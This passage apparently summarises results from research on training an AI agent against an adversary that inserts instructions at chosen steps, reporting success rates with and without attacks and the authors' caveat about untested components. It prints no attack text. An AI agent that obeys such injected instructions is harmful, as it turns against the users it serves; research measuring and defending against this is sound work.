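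This stage of training raised the agent's success rate from 54.3% to 57.5% under attack and from 79.3% to 81.3% without attacks. The gain was 5.8 points against the earliest version of the adversary but only 1.1 against the latest. Some of the adversary's rewards may reflect luck in the replays. Hashmi and colleagues caution that their evaluation doesn't isolate any single component, so the choice of step may not have contributed to the gain. Giving the same instructions at random steps would show whether it did.
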